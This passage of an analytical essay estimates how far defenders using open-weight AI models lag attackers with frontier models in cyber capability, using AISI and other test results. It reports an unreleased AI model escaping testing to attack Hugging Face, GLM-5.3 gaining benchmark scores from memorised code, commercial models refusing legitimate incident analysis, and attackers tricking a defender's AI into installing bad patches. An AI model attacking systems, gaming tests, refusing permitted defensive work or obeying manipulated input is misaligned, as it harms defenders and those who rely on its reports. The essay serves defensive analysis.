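The gap between the best closed models, which only their makers can run, and the best open-weight models gives a real value for *L*, because a defender who trusts only models that run on its own machines lags by about that much. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in 2026 at four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

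AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a small program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. AISI's second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this larger gap as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

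The lag shrinks unevenly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment's exploit test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

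GLM-5.3 came out in August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That puts it about four months behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI, which combines several cyber tests into one index, estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The lag therefore depends on the task, and a defender may be further behind at searching for vulnerabilities than at writing exploits, or the reverse.

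Both figures might be too low for a defender's own code. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what was changed. Memorisation does not help it find flaws that were already in the original, or flaws in private code outside its training data. However, Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both the attacker's and the defender's models.

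Open-weight models are also cheaper, an advantage that the lag in months doesn't measure. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and, at advertised prices, 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would raise *s* for flaws that the weaker model sometimes finds.

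The same gap can also favour the defender. If the defender has the best closed model and the attacker is a criminal with an open-weight one, *L* is minus four to minus seven months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give the same reason for Project Glasswing and say that models similar to Mythos "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but tests of GLM-5.3 by CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI also show that the model is strong. Four months is enough time for Mozilla, which controls Firefox's updates, but far too little for flaws in third-party code. At IBM and Red Hat's rate, about four-fifths of those flaws would remain after four months.

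### What six months means in capability

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI estimated this length at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. A defender who is six months behind therefore trails by a factor of

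2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

If the attacker's model can reliably do tasks that take an expert four hours, the defender's can do tasks that take about an hour and 40 minutes. With the older doubling time, the factor would be 1.7. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5 months, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.8. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities.

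Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend, because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit keeps models comparable but lowers their scores. The lengths of the longest tasks are also partly guesses, because few human experts had tried them.

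The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, the simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run there took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both figures are more than two and a half times those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months newer. These figures don't give a doubling time, because both models solved the test in every run they finished. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wrote in December that progress since April had been "striking" and that it had no evidence of a slowdown.

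An average factor can hide the fact that one model solves a particular task and another never does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the network in any attempt. A defender who had tested that network with Sol would have found no way in, and might have concluded that it was safe from GPT-6 Astra too.

The doubling time also changes *f* in the exposure calculation, because faster progress should bring more flaws within reach each month. Suppose that each doubling of the attacker's ability puts another 94 flaws within reach. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is 20 a month, as before. The number of open flaws is then

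open flaws = flaws per doubling × (*L* + *R*) / doubling time

so what counts is how many doublings fit into the total delay. With a lag of six months and two more for the fix, the delay is 1.7 doublings and 160 flaws are open. If AI improved so fast that its ability doubled every month, the same eight months would contain eight doublings, and 752 flaws would be open. The defender's model would trail by a factor of 64. Nobody has measured how many flaws a doubling uncovers, and a program may run out of them first. But the formula explains why Kokotajlo could reasonably fear a six-month lag in the middle of an explosion of progress, even if the same lag is tolerable at today's pace.

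### A lag in practice at Hugging Face

Commey recounts that the attacker in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was mainly an unreleased OpenAI model, while the security team had to analyse the attack with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were five to eight months old by then, according to AISI's tests.

GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate the attack. The records showed what the attacker had done, so a model could analyse them without being able to carry out the attack itself. Commey makes the general point that a model can be an adequate substitute for one task, such as finding vulnerabilities, but not for another, such as reconstructing an incident. The defender's lag therefore matters less for investigating an attack than for finding the flaws beforehand, although the investigation came too late to keep the attacker out.

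The case also shows that the time between release dates can understate the real lag. If an AI company runs a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the model turns hostile on the first day, a six-month lag is really nine months. Commey's model also allows for a delay between the release of an AI model's weights and the day a defender starts using it. A hospital that took three months to set up an open-weight model would have a lag of 12 months. With that lag and the same two months for repairs, the first formula gives 280 open flaws.

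Refusals also lengthened the lag. The commercial models would not do the analysis, so Hugging Face's team was in practice as far behind as a defender with only open-weight models. Defenders who expect to rely on a commercial model in an emergency should test beforehand whether it will analyze real attack records, and should keep a model on their own machines that will.

The most reliable protection would have been for OpenAI to run its security tests on machines with no route to the outside. The model could not then have reached Hugging Face, however many flaws it knew. At Hugging Face, the useful measures were those that work without knowing the flaw in advance, such as barriers between systems and quick detection of unusual activity.

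### Who wins in the long run

Schneier on Security's April 2026 essay describes a "self-healing network", in which AI agents would constantly scan all the software in use and patch each flaw as soon as they found it. This would bring *R* in the exposure calculation close to zero. Developers would also scan new code before releasing it, so flaws their own AI could find would never reach users. If defenders shared what they found, one discovery would protect everyone who used the same program.

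Schneier says AI would have to get better at writing secure code and producing reliable patches. He thinks patching may be harder than finding flaws, because a patch needs more testing and a wider understanding of the program. Licences would also have to change, since software makers now control when patches come out. A customer who used their own AI to patch a product would face questions of compatibility and liability. One reader replied with a smaller obstacle. His team's compiler costs $100,000 per licence, so the team could not let AI agents rebuild the program freely.

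Mozilla bases its optimism on its claim that Firefox's defects are finite. If so, once the old flaws are gone, *f* will fall from 20 a month to the rate at which programmers add new ones. At two a month, a defender who was six months behind would have only 16 open flaws instead of 160. This is the best reason to think that a lag becomes less dangerous with time, and it applies to a weaker defender as well as an equal one. But *f* falls this far only when the attacker's AI has no old flaws left to find, and a weaker defender can tell only when its own AI has none left to find. Schneier also notes that the software AI writes on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities, so the rate of new flaws may be rising.

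Six months earlier, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron published a more pessimistic essay on Schneier on Security. They say that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI threatens "to tip the scales completely". They argue that defenders have relied on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known, and on attackers not discovering details that defenders keep secret. AI weakens both protections, and it may let attackers look for new flaws during a break-in instead of months before. The essay ends with a sketch of a self-healing network, and the three writers call all of this speculation.

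The two essays are compatible if attackers do well first and defenders later. Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about old software. Schneier expects new software to favour the defender, but much existing software, especially in devices, has no security team and sometimes no way to receive updates. For such devices *R* is infinite, so every flaw within the attacker's reach stays open until somebody replaces or disconnects the device. A reader of the April essay adds that industries with strict safety rules cannot install fixes immediately, and expects the rules to take years to change.

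Another reader argues that offence will nearly always win when both sides have equal AI, because defence has to react. That is true of software already in use, but not of new code, which its developers can search first. Attackers may have a more lasting advantage in finding the flaws that remain. Schneier expects that once AI has removed the obvious flaws, the rest will be subtle and valuable, and attackers will look for those that nobody else can find. An attacker with the stronger model has the best chance of being the only one to find such a flaw.

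The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks organisations already have the tools they need to defend themselves. After the Zero Energy results, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told them to find and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also told them to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly. Cutting *R* from two months to a few hours would reduce the 76 open flaws in the example to about 36, all due to the lag. Haigh conceded that none of the advice was new. Organisations that have ignored it for years may not follow it now, so his confidence in the tools is weak evidence of how many will be safe.

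### An AI far beyond any yet measured

All the measured lags are between models a few months apart, so applying them to a hostile superintelligence means extending a trend well past the data. AISI, which designed Zero Energy, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. If a specialist institute can misjudge the next few months, a formula with made-up numbers is weak evidence about an AI many doublings ahead.

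The result can also make today's AI look more powerful than it is. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Haigh said the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. So even for current models, it is uncertain whether the attacker or an active defence would win.

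For a much stronger AI, the share *s* is the least reliable part of the calculation, because tests such as HoF-Bench measure it on flaws already found and understood. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, argues that current AI cannot reason its way to types of flaw that nobody has yet imagined, which he distinguishes from undiscovered flaws of a known type. AISI's report that the two OpenAI models did "original and experimental security research" in Zero Energy suggests that this limit may not last, though devising a new technique is a smaller step than discovering a new class of flaw.

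If a hostile AI discovered a new class of flaw, the weaker defender's *s* for those flaws would be zero, and *L* would be the time until a weaker model or a person thought of the same idea. The discovery could also open thousands of programs to attack on the same day, long before anyone had tools to look for the flaws. The defender might learn about the class by watching an attack, but that helps only if the first attacks leave the defender able to respond. Barriers based on proofs protect better against new classes, because a proof whose assumptions are true also covers attacks that nobody has imagined.

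Very fast growth is a separate problem. If the attacker's ability doubled every two weeks, a six-month lag would be 13 doublings, a factor of about 8,000. A model that strong might find no more flaws in a small, well-checked program than today's models do, because none would be left. Nobody knows how many doublings it would take to reach that point for a browser or an operating system. *R* would still be weeks or months wherever people have to approve and install the fix. A defender in that position could not catch up by searching, and would have to rely on having already removed flaws and cut off systems.

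Finally, an attacker may not need a flaw in the code. Schneier expects attackers to respond to better software by moving "up the stack", which includes deceiving users, stealing passwords, and using a system in ways it allows but its designers never intended. In Zero Energy, a badly configured router let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. A hospital could install a perfect version of Lantern and still lose its records if somebody misconfigured a router or gave a password to a convincing caller. The exposure calculation counts none of these risks, so a system with no open flaws could still be attacked successfully.

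Attackers can also target the defender's AI. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever fully prevent attackers from manipulating AI systems with misleading input. A self-healing network would let such systems change running software everywhere. A stronger attacker might then find it easier to trick the weaker model into installing a bad patch than to find a flaw the model had missed.
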